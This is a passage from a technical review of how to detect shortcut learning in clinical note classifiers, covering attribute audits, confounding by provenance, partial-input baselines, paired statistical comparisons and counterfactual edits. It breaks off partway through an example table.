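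A utility of 0.05 is hard to interpret, so G-AUDIT can optionally convert it into a possible loss of AUROC. The auditor adds an artificial mark, such as an extra token in each text, that perfectly matches the label, and flips it on randomly chosen examples until its utility falls to that of the real attribute. The auditor then trains the diagnostic model and compares its AUROC between test data with the same pattern and test data where the mark always indicates the wrong label. For the skin images, the AUROC fell by about 0.2. This drop is an approximate worst case, because a real attribute is harder to detect than an artificial mark and its relationship with the label seldom reverses completely.

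### Medical specialty and stigmatising language

Drenkow and colleagues also audited 5,201 passages from health records at Johns Hopkins. Each passage contains a word or phrase that may express a negative attitude to the patient, with ten words on either side. The classifier labels what the phrase implies. For example, "claims" may cast doubt on the patient in "claims to brush their teeth" but not in "insurance claims". The three tasks concern the patient's credibility and obstinacy, compliance with treatment, and appearance or demeanour.

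The recorded attributes were race, sex and the medical specialty that the passage came from. Specialty had higher utility than race or sex for compliance and appearance. For credibility, all three had fairly low utility, although sex was easier to detect than any other attribute in any task. Training a separate attribute model for each label made little difference.

An auditor who checked only race and sex would therefore have missed the most useful attribute in two of the three tasks. Race and sex remain relevant even when specialty is checked. All the obstetrics and gynaecology patients were women, and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black, so a model that relies on specialty can treat patients differently by sex and race.

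G-AUDIT flags possible shortcuts, such as specialty, but does not show that a trained classifier uses them. A clinician has to decide whether a flagged attribute is a legitimate clinical reason for the label. G-AUDIT also covers only recorded attributes. The orthopaedic team kept only the text, language and label, so language is the only attribute that anyone outside the hospital could audit.

### What the script alone predicts

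Ali and colleagues published class counts that let us calculate the utility of language in the natural-prevalence set. The label has an entropy of 2.27 bits, which falls to 1.91 bits when the language is known, so language removes about 16% of the uncertainty. On G-AUDIT's scale, this would be a utility of roughly 0.16 to 0.23, depending on how it is rescaled, which is at least three times the highest utility in the skin images. Nearly all of this utility comes from Punjabi, because English and Hindi have almost the same class frequencies.

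Language is also very easy to detect, since each of the three languages has its own script. Even if the tokeniser lacks Gurmukhi letters, a long run of unknown tokens would mark a note as Punjabi.

Classifying the notes by script alone, without reading them, gives a measure of how well script predicts the label. Always guessing hip, the most common label overall, is right for 50,632 of the 134,979 notes, or 37.5%. Guessing hip for notes in English and Hindi script and spinal for those in Punjabi script is right for 73,905 notes, or 54.8%, a gain of 17 percentage points.

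The team kept the class proportions the same in the test set, so DistilBERT's accuracy can be compared directly with the share of the most common label:

| Language | Most common label | Share of notes | DistilBERT's accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Hip | 53.9% | 70.8% | 16.9 points |
| Hindi | Hip | 53.9% | 68.4% | 14.5 points |
| Punjabi | Spinal | 56.4% | 63.0% | 6.6 points |

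Labelling every Punjabi note "spinal" would be nearly as accurate as the 63% result, even though there are six labels. Any accuracy reported for unevenly distributed classes should appear alongside the share of the most common class.

DistilBERT uses more than the script to predict the label. It finds 70.7% of the Punjabi hip notes, although they make up only 4.7% of the Punjabi notes, while the script-only rule finds none. DistilBERT also has a higher macro-F1 in Punjabi, 0.64 compared with 0.12 for the rule, which has an F1 of zero on five of the six labels.

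### What balancing the classes removes

In the controlled set, each label makes up a sixth of the notes in every language. Language therefore has a utility of exactly zero for predicting the label, and the script-only rule is right only 16.7% of the time. DistilBERT scores about 0.8 in Hindi and Punjabi on this set, which it could not do by guessing each language's most common label.

Balancing the number of notes per label does not remove cues inside a class, because it does not change the share of each class's notes that contain the cue. Suppose there are six labels, and a template heading appears on 80% of English hip notes and 5% of all other English notes. A random draw of 1,000 English notes per label will include about 800 hip notes with the heading and 250 other notes with it. A classifier that labels every note with the heading "hip" will be right about 76% of the time on those notes,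 compared with 17% for a random guess.

The same is true of a doctor's style, an abbreviation or a date format. To remove such a cue, the team would have to know about it and balance it too. An auditor should also calculate the utility of each attribute separately for each language. If a template appears with hip complaints in English and spinal complaints in Punjabi, pooling the languages can make it look less useful than it is.

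### When the link between hospital and label changes

Pooling notes from several hospitals gives a model more varied training data but can create a new shortcut. If one hospital's notes have a higher share of positive labels, the model can learn to recognise the hospital and use that to predict the label. Researchers call this confounding by provenance. The problem becomes visible only when the hospitals' shares of positive labels change, which Landeiro and Culotta call confounding shift.

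Ding, Sheng and colleagues (2023) measured the effect in *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification*, using 4,405 passages about patients' social history that annotators had checked for mentions of drug abuse. Of the 2,528 passages from pain patients at the University of Washington, 41.1% were positive, compared with 19.8% of the 1,877 from intensive care patients in the MIMIC-III database. The gap probably reflects how the notes were chosen rather than how common drug abuse was at each place, because the compilers had deliberately sought out risk factors such as drug use.

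Ding and colleagues drew training sets of 2,000 notes in which 50% of the Washington notes and 20% of the MIMIC notes were positive. They drew test sets of 500 notes with many ratios between the two shares, including ones where MIMIC had far more positives than Washington. The mix of hospitals and the overall share of positives stayed the same, so only the link between hospital and label changed.

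The classifier was a logistic regression that used the presence of each word as a feature. Its score was the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which summarises precision across all levels of recall and has a maximum of 1. The AUPRC fell from 0.95 to 0.87 as a larger share of the positive notes came from MIMIC, a real but modest loss. Notes that mention drug abuse usually name the drug, so the model can probably classify them with little information about the hospital.

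Landeiro and Culotta, in *Robust Text Classification in the Presence of Confounding Bias*, found a much larger drop in a task where the text is less informative about the label. They predicted whether Twitter users lived in New York or Los Angeles, and varied how strongly gender was linked to city. Accuracy fell from 85% to 60% as the link in the test data diverged from the link in the training data.

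### Adjusting for the hospital

Both teams tried to prevent the loss with backdoor adjustment, a method from causal statistics. During training, the model receives the hospital as an extra input beside the text. When it classifies a new note, it does not receive the hospital. Instead, it calculates the probability of the label once for each hospital and averages the results, weighted by each hospital's share of the training notes:

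p(label | text) = Σ p(label | text, hospital) × p(hospital)

Suppose a note would get a probability of 0.7 as a Washington note and 0.4 as a MIMIC note. If each hospital supplied half the training notes, the formula averages the two probabilities to get 0.55. It treats every note as if it might have come from either hospital.

The extra input matters most during training. Logistic regression usually penalises large weights, so it favours a few strong features over many weak ones. When the hospital is given as an input, words that merely identify it add little to the prediction, and their weights shrink. Landeiro and Culotta saw this in the Twitter data, where the weights of words typical of men or women moved close to zero while words typical of each city kept most of their weight. Making the extra input numerically larger strengthens the effect.

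With this stronger adjustment, accuracy rose from 60% to 81% in one setting with a large shift, and fell by about two points when there was no shift. Ding and colleagues found smaller gains. When the positives had shifted strongly toward MIMIC, adjustment raised the AUPRC by 0.02 to 0.04 with words as features, and by 0.04 to 0.06 with vectors from Sentence-BERT, an encoder that produces one vector per passage. When the positives were even more concentrated at Washington than in training, adjustment lowered the AUPRC by 0.01 to 0.02, which makes sense because the old shortcut now predicted the label even better.

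Adjusting for an attribute guards against shortcut learning, but it can do more harm than good if the attribute is a legitimate reason for the label. Landeiro and Culotta found cases of "over-adjustment", in which controlling for certain attributes reduced accuracy. Adjusting for age in the orthopaedic data would probably also reduce accuracy, because older age makes a hip fracture more likely. The method also requires the attribute to be recorded for every training note. Ding and colleagues did not fine-tune an encoder, and they left combining adjustment with fine-tuning to future work.

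### Reversing the link for neural networks

*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) compares 18 ways of training neural text classifiers when the link between source and label reverses between training and testing. Positives were about four times as common in one source as in the other in the training data, and the ratio was reversed in the test data. The two labels were equally common throughout, as were the two sources.

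They reported worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy in whichever group of test items the model handles worst. These are the results after the reversal:

| Training method | Drug abuse in clinical notes | Death in intensive care | Hate speech | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Repeating items from small groups | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Discarding items from large groups | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
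| Best of the other methods (LISA) | 0.87 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.62 |

The drug abuse notes are the ones Ding and colleagues used, and the model again performed fairly well on them. Predicting death from a clinical note is much harder, and a model with ordinary training did worse than random guessing in the worst group. A model seems to rely more on the source when the text is less informative about the label.

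Tan and colleagues checked the model throughout ordinary training and found no stopping point at which it did nearly as well after the link between source and label was reversed as before. Most of the specialised methods, many of which try to make the model's vectors similar across sources, hardly improved on ordinary training. Removing the link from the training data was the most reliable remedy.

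### Matched samples and what they cost

Discarding notes to remove the link between attribute and label is a form of matched sampling. The researcher sorts the notes into cells, one for each combination of attribute and label, and keeps the same number from every cell, so the smallest cell determines the size of the dataset. In the drug abuse data, the smallest cell contains the 371 positive MIMIC notes. The researcher would therefore keep 1,484 notes (four cells of 371) and discard about two thirds of the original 4,405.

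Balancing the training data so that every combination of label and attribute is equally common can reduce accuracy more than the shortcut does. In Landeiro and Culotta's experiment on film reviews, the attribute was whether the film was horror, and positive reviews of horror films were scarce. Equalising the four combinations left so little training data that accuracy was about ten points lower than with the other methods.

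However, the cells do not need to be equal, because utility is zero whenever each label makes up the same share of notes at both hospitals. Discarding only negative MIMIC notes until 41.1% of the rest are positive, as in Washington, would leave 902 MIMIC notes and all 2,528 from Washington. This would keep 78% of the data instead of 34%.

The orthopaedic team could do the same. For each label, they would find the language with the fewest notes and cut the notes in the other two languages to that number. This would leave 1,176 spinal, 6,116 musculoskeletal, 6,112 bone, 2,120 hip, 4,013 "other" and 1,089 "unknown" notes in each language. The total would be 61,878 notes, more than three times the size of the controlled set, and knowing a note's language would still not help predict its label. The classes would remain uneven, but always guessing the most common one would be right only 30% of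 the time.

Balancing the data quickly becomes harder as the number of attributes grows. Six labels and three languages make 18 cells, and adding five departments makes 90, some of which may be empty. Tan and colleagues point out that with hundreds of rare categories, such as accompanying illnesses or medications, the rarest one needed for the analysis limits the sample size. Repeating notes from small cells avoids discarding data, but the model then trains on the same few notes many times, and repeating them before splitting the data creates leakage.

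### Worst-group scores

A worst-group score costs less because it leaves the training data alone. The tester calculates accuracy for each combination of label and attribute and reports the lowest. When the groups are combinations of label and language, accuracy within a group is the same as the recall for that label in that language. These are the lowest values for the four baseline encoders in the natural-prevalence set, beside their average accuracy over the three languages:

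| Encoder | Average accuracy | Lowest recall | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 67.4% | 52.3% | Musculoskeletal, Punjabi |
| IndicBERT | 73.6% | 52.7% | "Unknown", Hindi |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 75.3% | 56.2% | Hip, English |
| mDeBERTa | 77.4% | 48.0% | Bone, English |

mDeBERTa has the best average and the worst weak spot, missing more than half of the English bone notes. Someone choosing an encoder by average accuracy would not notice this.

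The lowest recall is unreliable because some groups are small. The Hindi test set has only about 170 "unknown" notes, which gives IndicBERT's 52.7% a standard error of nearly four points. The lowest of 18 such figures also tends to be below its true value by chance. Estimating each recall to within five points either way requires up to about 380 notes per group. Only 2.4% of English notes are "unknown", so an ordinary random sample would need about 16,000 English notes to include that many, which is more than twice the number in the test set.

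Tan and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy before the reversal was a poor guide to worst-group accuracy after it. Their groups were presumably not combinations of source and label, because changing the mix of notes does not change a model's accuracy within such a combination. If testers group notes by both source and label, they can therefore calculate the effect of a reversal from ordinary test results.

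For the orthopaedic notes, the calculation gives English and Hindi the class frequencies of Punjabi, and Punjabi those of English, while keeping DistilBERT's recalls as they are:

| Language | DistilBERT's accuracy, original frequencies | DistilBERT's accuracy, swapped frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| English | 70.8% | 73.5% |
| Hindi | 68.4% | 63.9% |
| Punjabi | 63.0% | 65.9% |

The average barely changes, from 67.4% to 67.8%, while the script-only rule would fall from 54.8% to about 4%. If the published recalls are correct, DistilBERT does not depend on the link between language and label, even in the set where that link is strong.

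The recalls are more even than expected, though. Ordinary training on uneven classes usually makes a model favour the common ones, but DistilBERT's lowest recall in English is on hip notes, which make up more than half the total. The team may have given rare classes extra weight in training without mentioning it.

The published precisions cannot resolve this question, because at least one conflicts with the recalls. DistilBERT's reported precision of 0.682 on English hip notes implies that it wrongly labelled 16.8% of all English notes "hip". But the recalls imply that mislabelled non-hip notes, including those wrongly labelled "hip", make up only 11.3% of all English notes.

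The results for the three large language models have a similar problem. The models were not trained on these notes, so their recall for each label should not depend on how common the label is. The controlled notes were drawn at random from each class of the natural-prevalence set, so mean recall should be about the same in both sets. But for DeepSeek in English, mean recall is 0.26 in the controlled set and 0.69 in the natural-prevalence set.

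A confusion matrix for each language, counting notes by true and predicted label, would resolve most of this. It would also show whether DistilBERT's mistakes tend towards "hip" in English and "spinal" in Punjabi, as they would if the script influenced its predictions when the text was unclear.

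## Comparing the score with models that cannot understand the note

An audit of attributes covers only what the hospital recorded. Simple classifiers learn from the notes themselves, so they can also pick up unrecorded cues. The tester trains a simple classifier without some of the information that a clinical reading would need, such as word order or everything after the first sentence, and compares its score with the encoder's. If the scores match, the missing information is not necessary to reach that score, so the score is no evidence that the encoder uses it.

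A baseline that succeeds on part of the input shows that a cue exists, but not that other models use it. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), which applies similar tests to AI judges, repeats this warning from earlier work. Comparing the encoder with such a baseline therefore limits what a reader can conclude from a score, but it does not show that the encoder relies on a shortcut.

Ali and colleagues do not list a word-counting classifier or any other baseline that cannot understand the notes. Comparing their five encoders with one another cannot reveal a simple cue that all five use. Training a word-counting classifier on the 4,200 controlled notes in one language takes a few seconds on a laptop, so it is the quickest of the checks still missing from the study.

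### Word and character classifiers

A word n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. "Pain in left hip" contains four single words and three pairs. The tester lists every word and pair in the training notes, counts how often each occurs in a note, and usually scales up the counts of terms that occur in few notes (TF-IDF). A logistic regression then learns one weight for each combination of term and label, and adds up the weights to score a note.

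This word classifier is not pretrained and uses almost no information about word order. The word "hip" adds the same amount to the hip score in "pain in hip" as in "no pain in hip, pain in lower back". A character n-gram classifier works in the same way but counts strings of, for example, two to five letters. It can connect "hip" with "hips", or two spellings of a Hindi word, which the word classifier treats as unrelated.

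Standard software can badly weaken the baseline in Hindi. By default, the Python library scikit-learn treats Devanagari vowel signs as breaks between words and then discards single letters. It keeps कमर ("lower back"), which has no such signs, but splits कूल्हे ("hip") into single letters and discards them all. A tester who didn't notice this would get a poor baseline and credit the encoder with the difference. Splitting the text at spaces and punctuation solves the problem.

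It's also worth running the classifier on the encoder's own tokens. This matters most in Punjabi, where the English tokeniser may replace most words with the unknown token, so a baseline trained on the original Gurmukhi text would have more information than the encoder. Training the baseline on the tokens gives it the same information as the encoder, except for most of the token order.

### Keeping the comparison fair

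The encoder and the baseline need the same training, validation and test notes. The tester takes the baseline's vocabulary and term weights from the training notes alone, chooses settings on the validation notes, and uses the test notes only once. If rare classes were given extra weight in training the encoder, or long notes were cut off, as Ali and colleagues did at 256 tokens, the same should be done for the baseline.

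The two models should also get a similar amount of tuning. Ali and colleagues fixed the learning rate in advance, trained each encoder for at most ten passes over the data, and kept the version with the best validation macro-F1, so they chose among at most ten candidates per encoder. A baseline could also have ten candidates, for example five strengths of the penalty on large weights, each tried with words and with character strings.

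Poor tuning of either model can make the comparison misleading. An encoder may seem to understand the notes only because the baseline was poorly tuned, and a tie is little evidence of what encoders can do if the encoder itself was poorly tuned. *Does the magic of BERT apply to medical code assignment* found that an older type of neural network, when carefully trained, outperformed attention-based models at assigning the more frequent diagnosis codes to American hospital records.

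### Parts of notes and shuffled notes

Another kind of baseline receives only part of each note. An invented note might read, "Ortho clinic 2. Pain in left hip for 5 days. Cannot climb stairs."

| Input | What remains of the example | What a high score would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Header only | Ortho clinic 2 | The clinic or its template predicts the label |
| First sentence of the complaint | Pain in left hip for 5 days | The main complaint is enough |
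| Length and digits | 13 words; 2; 5 | Formatting or record-keeping habits predict the label |
| Everything except body parts | Ortho clinic 2. Pain in left … for 5 days. Cannot climb stairs | Other symptoms or incidental cues predict the label |

The tester should train a new model for each version. A model trained on whole notes may fail on a bare header only because it has never received such short input, so its failure would not show that the header lacks information about the label. The natural baseline is guessing the most common label or, if the languages are pooled, the script-only rule.

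To test word order, the tester shuffles the words within every note, retrains the encoder and compares the scores. Whole words have to move together, because shuffling tokens would break up Hindi words that the tokeniser has split into letters, and the test would then measure the loss of words as well as the loss of order. Shuffling only the test notes instead tests whether the already trained model depends on order, but the result is harder to interpret because shuffled text is unlike the model's training data.

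Many short complaints keep most of their meaning when their words are shuffled. "Hip left in pain" is still about a hip. However, "no hip pain, back pain" and "no back pain, hip pain" contain exactly the same words and need different labels. If a model scores the same on shuffled notes as on intact ones, the test set has too few such notes to measure whether a model can handle them.

*Beyond Leaderboards* (2020), a survey of weaknesses in language benchmarks, treats masking, dropping and shuffling words as forms of the same test. It describes reading-comprehension datasets on which models given text altered in these ways scored nearly as well as models given the original text.

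### Half of each pair in MedNLI

The clearest clinical result comes from MedNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. The first sentence of each pair, the premise, comes from the medical history in an American intensive care record. Physicians wrote three hypotheses to pair with each premise: one definitely true given the premise, one that might be true and one definitely false. A model has to classify each hypothesis as one of these three kinds.

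The task should be impossible without the premise. In *MedNLI Is Not Immune*, Herlihy and Rudinger (2021) trained fastText, a simple classifier that averages word vectors, on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 62.6% of the 1,422 test items correctly, compared with 33.3% for guessing. The 95% confidence interval is about 60% to 65%, so luck cannot explain the result.

*Lessons from Natural Language Inference in the Clinical Domain* (Romanov and Shivade, 2018), which introduced MedNLI, had already noted the problem. It reported a score of 61.9 for a similar classifier, compared with 67.0 and 53.9 on two general datasets that MedNLI was modelled on. Physicians rather than crowdworkers wrote MedNLI's sentences, but this evidently did not prevent the problem.

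Herlihy and Rudinger looked for the cause in the physicians' writing habits. For a false sentence about a very sick patient, physicians often wrote that all was well, as in "normal heart rhythm". Of the pairs that fitted this pattern, 83.8% were contradictions. For a sentence that might be true, physicians tended to supply a likely cause, such as smoking or obesity. For a true sentence, they often restated a detail of the premise in general terms, such as replacing a drug's name with "antibiotics".

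The words that best predicted the class were all uncommon. The most frequent, "smoking", occurred in only 0.42% of the training examples in its class. The classifier must have combined many weak cues, which a search for a few strongly predictive words would have missed. Testing hypothesis length alone would also have found very little, because the average was between 5.2 and 5.6 words in all three classes.

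When Herlihy and Rudinger gave fastText the premise as well, its accuracy fell to 51%, probably because it could not represent which sentence each word came from. A baseline with more information can therefore do worse, so a tester should try several baselines and compare the encoder with the best one.

They also separated the easy pairs from the difficult ones. On the difficult test pairs, the hypothesis-only model was right 40% of the time, barely above the 37% it would get by always giving the most common label. But they made the difficult set by removing pairs that simple classifiers get right, so a lower score for another simple classifier is largely a result of how the pairs were selected.

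In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022), Srikanth and Rudinger tested whether models that receive both sentences ignore the premise in general English. They took items that a partial-input model had labelled correctly and changed the premise so that another label became correct. The full models had learned to use the premise, even when the other sentence contained a strong cue to the original label. This is good evidence that a high partial-input score doesn't prove that a full model ignores the premise, but it comes from other datasets and doesn't show that a clinical encoder uses the note.

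### Simple models on real clinical documents

MedNLI's sentences were written for a benchmark, but simpler models have also done well on ordinary clinical documents. Most of these comparisons, however, use simpler neural networks rather than word counts. In *Limitations of Transformers on Clinical Text Classification*, Gao and colleagues (2021) adapted BERT to long documents in four ways and tested it on hospital discharge summaries and cancer pathology reports. BERT often failed to beat two simpler networks. One of these, HiSAN, processes a document in short segments and then combines them. Gao and colleagues suggest that the right label for such documents may depend more on a few key words or phrases than on the meaning of whole passages.

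*Path-BigBird* later compared HiSAN with transformers built for long documents, using 394,351 pathology reports as the test set. The transformers were ahead, but not by much:

| Task | Measure | HiSAN | Best transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site of the cancer | Micro-F1 | 92.82 | 93.26 |
| Site of the cancer | Macro-F1 | 69.81 | 71.25 |
| Subsite | Micro-F1 | 70.71 | 72.53 |
| Subsite | Macro-F1 | 34.06 | 35.76 |

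Micro-F1 equals accuracy when each report gets exactly one label. The 0.44-point difference in the first row is too large to be chance on so many reports, but it is small enough that the score mostly measures what the simpler network can also do. The transformers might have gained more with longer training, because the researchers trained HiSAN until it stopped improving but gave the transformers a fixed number of passes.

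Outside English, comparisons with lexical baselines seem to be rare. Villena, Bravo-Marquez and Dunstan (2025), in *NLP modeling recommendations for restricted data availability in clinical settings*, tested models on Spanish referrals from Chile's public waiting lists. They trained no word-counting classifier of their own, but they did compare encoders with different amounts of relevant pretraining. These are the macro-F1 scores after fine-tuning:

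| Task | XLM-RoBERTa (multilingual) | Spanish encoder | Spanish clinical encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority of the referral | 88.85% | 88.58% | 88.80% |
| Medical specialty, 48 classes | 51.71% | 52.50% | 53.79% |
| Marking clinical terms | 11.09% | 22.59% | 34.46% |

The Spanish clinical encoder scored about one and a half times as high as the general Spanish encoder at marking terms, but the two scored almost the same on priority. A score of 89% on priority is therefore no evidence of clinical knowledge gained in pretraining. Villena and colleagues found that a small part of the training data was enough for a nearly optimal score on priority, and concluded that the task is not very complex. An earlier system had already reached 80%. Priority depends on a Chilean law that guarantees treatment within a set time for specific health problems, so much of the task is probably recognising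 the names of those problems.

Some newer work does include a lexical baseline. *Generalistic or Specific Embeddings, Which is Better?* (2026) compares encoders that search for Spanish diagnosis codes with BM25, a formula that ranks texts by the words they share with the query. The comparison measures how much of the result can be explained by word overlap. But BM25 doesn't learn from labelled examples, so a trained n-gram classifier would be a stronger baseline for the orthopaedic notes.

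### When a keyword is a good reason

In MedNLI, a hypothesis on its own should not reveal its label, so any success without the premise is suspicious. In the orthopaedic notes, however, a complaint that contains the word "hip" usually should get the hip label. If a word-counting model ties with an encoder on such notes, the most likely explanation may be that the task is easy.

Researchers disagree about how to treat words that predict labels. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue that in complex language tasks every correlation between a simple feature and a label is spurious, because context can always change what a word contributes. "Good" suggests a favourable film review, but "not good" doesn't, and a model that does well only because negation is rare has not learned the language. Under this view, each word in a dataset that properly tests understanding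 would occur equally often with every label.

This leads to a simple statistical test. For each word, the auditor compares the share of each label among the texts containing it with the share expected if the labels were equally likely. *Less Learn Shortcut* (Du, Yan and colleagues, 2022) starts from the same view and gives an example from a dataset with two labels. The Chinese word for "handy" occurs in 35 training examples, and 33 of them have the same label, which is more than five standard errors from an even split.

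Du and colleagues use a cruder rule. They call a word biased if it occurs at least three times and at least 80% of its examples have the same label. By this rule, 41% of their training examples contain a biased word. But if there are two equally common labels, a word that is unrelated to them and occurs three times still has a 25% chance of appearing under only one label, so many of the rarer words on such a list could be there by chance.

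A different problem with the statistical test is that, in clinical notes, it can rank the body part that defines the label far above an actual shortcut. Suppose 900 of the English notes in the controlled set contain "hip", and 800 of these have the hip label. The share is 89% instead of the expected 17%, a difference of 58 standard errors. If a clinic's letterhead is the shortcut and appears on 60 notes, 40 of them labelled hip, the difference is only about ten standard errors.

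Eisenstein, in *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022), objects that word–label correlations are not all alike, because a word can predict the label even when changing the word should not change the correct label. Such correlations are the most worrying because they often fail in new settings. For example, replacing "hip" with "knee" should change an orthopaedic label, but replacing the letterhead should not.

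*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) adds that many words fall between these extremes, because the label depends on them but they do not determine it on their own. In "hip normal, pain from lower back", for example, a model should not be trained to ignore "hip", but it should not choose the label from that word alone.

Eisenstein's distinction is more useful for clinical notes, because Gardner and colleagues limit their claim to complex language understanding, and sorting short complaints by body part may not qualify. Their argument still applies when someone cites a high score as evidence of understanding, since a model that only spots "hip" has not shown that it understands the complaint, even if the word is a legitimate clue.

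To separate clinical evidence from other cues, a tester can ask a clinician to read the terms with the largest weights in the n-gram classifier and mark those that would justify the label. The tester then trains one baseline on the marked terms and another on all the other terms. If the first baseline scores nearly as well as the encoder, the task is easy. If the second also scores well, the notes contain other cues that a model could use, though some of these may be symptoms or misspellings that the clinician overlooked.

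*Predicting which patients with cancer will see a psychiatrist or counsellor* compared its models with a simple rule that used only the words "psychiatrist" and "counsel", to check whether the models were merely detecting that an oncologist planned a referral. The comparison suggested that they were doing more. The researchers concede that some predictions may rest on words such as "depression" or "anxiety", though these are reasonable grounds for predicting a visit to a psychiatrist. The models also used the names of local cities, which the researchers say would not carry over to other regions.

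Ali and colleagues already have most of what they need for a keyword baseline. The filter in their second preprint checks each label against a physician-reviewed list of supporting symptoms. It accepted the labels on 72.3% of 5,000 notes, and 84.4% of those labels were correct, so the list supports the correct label in at least 61% of all the notes (0.723 × 0.844). If the list rarely supported a second label in the same notes, looking up symptoms would classify about 61% of all the notes correctly without any training. IndicBERT-HPA classified 71.5% of them correctly.

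### Cues that a weak baseline misses

A low baseline score can mean that the task requires more than word counts, or that the baseline was unable to use the shortcut. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019), Feng and colleagues give examples in which the second sentence describes a crying child, whether the correct label is contradiction or entailment. A model given only that sentence has no basis for choosing between the labels. But in every contradiction they list, the first sentence mentions a camera. A model given both sentences could learn to predict contradiction when a camera and crying appear together, without using the fact that the child in the first sentence is smiling.

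A classifier based on word counts can also miss a shortcut that an encoder can use. Suppose a hospital has two templates, A and B, and two typists, 1 and 2, each with a characteristic abbreviation. Hip notes come from typist 1 using template A or typist 2 using template B, and spinal notes come from the other two combinations. If all four combinations are equally common, each template and each abbreviation occurs equally often with both labels. A classifier that adds up word weights gets 50% from these cues, while an encoder that combines them can get 100% without using the complaint.

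That example is contrived, but a word classifier would also have missed the country-or-city cue that Zhou and colleagues planted, because it would have had no weights for place names that appeared only in the test texts. BERT's higher score would then have looked like evidence of understanding.

An encoder can also outscore an n-gram classifier by handling the same keywords better. It may recognise a misspelt "hip" or a synonym that was absent from the n-gram classifier's training data. This is useful in a hospital, but it does not require understanding how the parts of a complaint relate to each other.

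### Reading a gap of three points

Suppose someone ran the missing baseline on the Hindi notes in the controlled set. DistilBERT's reported accuracy of 84.3% is about 759 of the 900 test notes. Let a character n-gram classifier get 729 right, or 81.0%. The second figure is invented, as is the overlap between the two models:

| | N-gram classifier right | N-gram classifier wrong |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT right | 690 | 69 |
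| DistilBERT wrong | 39 | 102 |

Taken separately, the 95% confidence intervals are 82.0% to 86.7% for DistilBERT and 78.4% to 83.6% for the baseline. They overlap, which could tempt a reader to call the result a tie. But both models labelled the same notes, so only the notes on which they disagree affect the gap. With g notes that only the encoder gets right, l notes that only the baseline gets right, and n notes in all:

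gap = (g − l) / n

standard error = √(g + l − (g − l)²/n) / n

The gap here is 30/900, or 3.3 points, with a standard error of 1.15 points. The 95% interval is 1.1 to 5.6 points, so DistilBERT is better on notes like these. The interval depends on how many errors the models share, which a reader cannot tell from the two accuracies alone. If the models shared no errors, the interval for the same gap would be −0.5 to 7.2 points. Researchers should therefore publish each model's prediction for every note.

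The gap between DistilBERT and the baseline is real but small. Guessing would get 16.7%, so DistilBERT is 67.7 points above guessing and the baseline, which only counts strings of letters, is 64.3 points above it. The baseline therefore reaches 95% of DistilBERT's lead over guessing. Nearly all of DistilBERT's 84.3% would then be compatible with simple string matching, and only the remaining few points would need another explanation.

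Some researchers report only how the stronger model does on items that the baseline gets wrong. DistilBERT is right on 69 of those 171 notes, or 40%. *Auditing Failure Attribution* points out that this method counts the gains but leaves out the losses, which here are the 39 notes that DistilBERT gets wrong and the baseline gets right.

The interval accounts only for chance differences in which notes ended up in the test set. It does not account for variation between training runs, and it is too narrow if some patients have several notes. At the same rate of disagreement, measuring the gap to within one point either way would take about 4,600 test notes, fewer than the 6,750 per language in the natural-prevalence set.

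Macro-F1 is not a simple share of correct answers, so its interval needs a different method. The tester draws 900 test notes at random with replacement, calculates both models' macro-F1 on them, records the difference, and repeats this a few thousand times. The interval is the middle 95% of the differences. *Path-BigBird*'s intervals for macro-F1 are about 0.14 points either way, the width that the formula for a simple percentage gives. They are probably too narrow, because macro-F1 gives a rare cancer site with a handful of reports as much weight as a common one.

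Finally, someone should read the 108 notes on which the two models disagree. A bilingual physician who doesn't know which model was right could mark the notes that mention two body parts or record that a symptom is absent. If most of the notes that only DistilBERT classified correctly are in this group, it may be using how the words relate to one another. If most of them have unusual spellings instead, it is probably just better at recognising words.

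## Editing notes and inspecting the model to see what a prediction depends on

Notes on which two models disagree differ in many ways, so reading them may suggest why one model was right but rarely proves it. Editing a note is a more direct test. The tester changes only one detail and runs the trained model on both versions. This is a counterfactual edit if the tester knows in advance how the change should affect the label. Unlike partial-input tests, which require training a new model, edits test the model that a hospital would use.

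In software engineering, behavioural testing means checking a program only through its inputs and outputs. *Beyond Accuracy* (2020) applied the idea to language models with CheckList, a tool for generating large numbers of test sentences. In a user study, people with CheckList wrote more than twice as many tests and found almost three times as many bugs as people without it.

### Edits that should and should not change the label

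An orthopaedic label should stay the same when the tester changes the patient's sex, the hospital header, the spelling of a word or the script, for example by writing Hindi in Latin letters instead of Devanagari. The label should change when the tester negates a symptom, moves it to another part of the body, or attributes it to someone other than the patient.

A model has to pass tests with edits that should change the label and with edits that should not. A program that answers "hip" to every note never changes its prediction, so it would get a perfect score on the second kind. Jullien, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *SemEval-2024 Task 2*, therefore used two scores in a contest on reports of breast cancer trials. Consistency is the share of label-preserving edits after which the prediction stays the same, whether or not it was correct. Faithfulness is the share of label-changing edits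 after which the prediction changes, counting only cases where the original prediction was correct.

Their task had only two labels, so a changed prediction was automatically correct. With six orthopaedic labels, a model could change its prediction from hip to bone when the right answer is spinal. The tester should therefore count a label-changing edit as passed only if the new prediction is correct.

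The procedure starts with real test notes whose labels physicians agree on. The tester makes one edit in each copy of a note and changes every other detail that depends on it. If the tester moved the pain from the hip to the lower back but left "hip X-ray ordered" in place, the note would have no clear label. A physician then labels the edited note without knowing the model's prediction, and the tester discards any note that did not get the intended label. The edited notes should stay out of the training data. Jullien and colleagues left the training set unedited and kept the details of the edits secret until testing closed, so that models could not learn the pattern of the edits.

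### One note through four edits

Suppose most of a hospital's hip notes come from clinic 2 and most of its spinal notes from clinic 5. Suppose also that one model relies on the clinic number to classify a note, and another labels a note "hip" whenever it contains that word.

| Edit | Note | Correct label | Model relying on the header | Model relying on "hip" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ortho clinic 2. Woman, 58. Left hip pain for 5 days. No back pain. | Hip | Hip | Hip |
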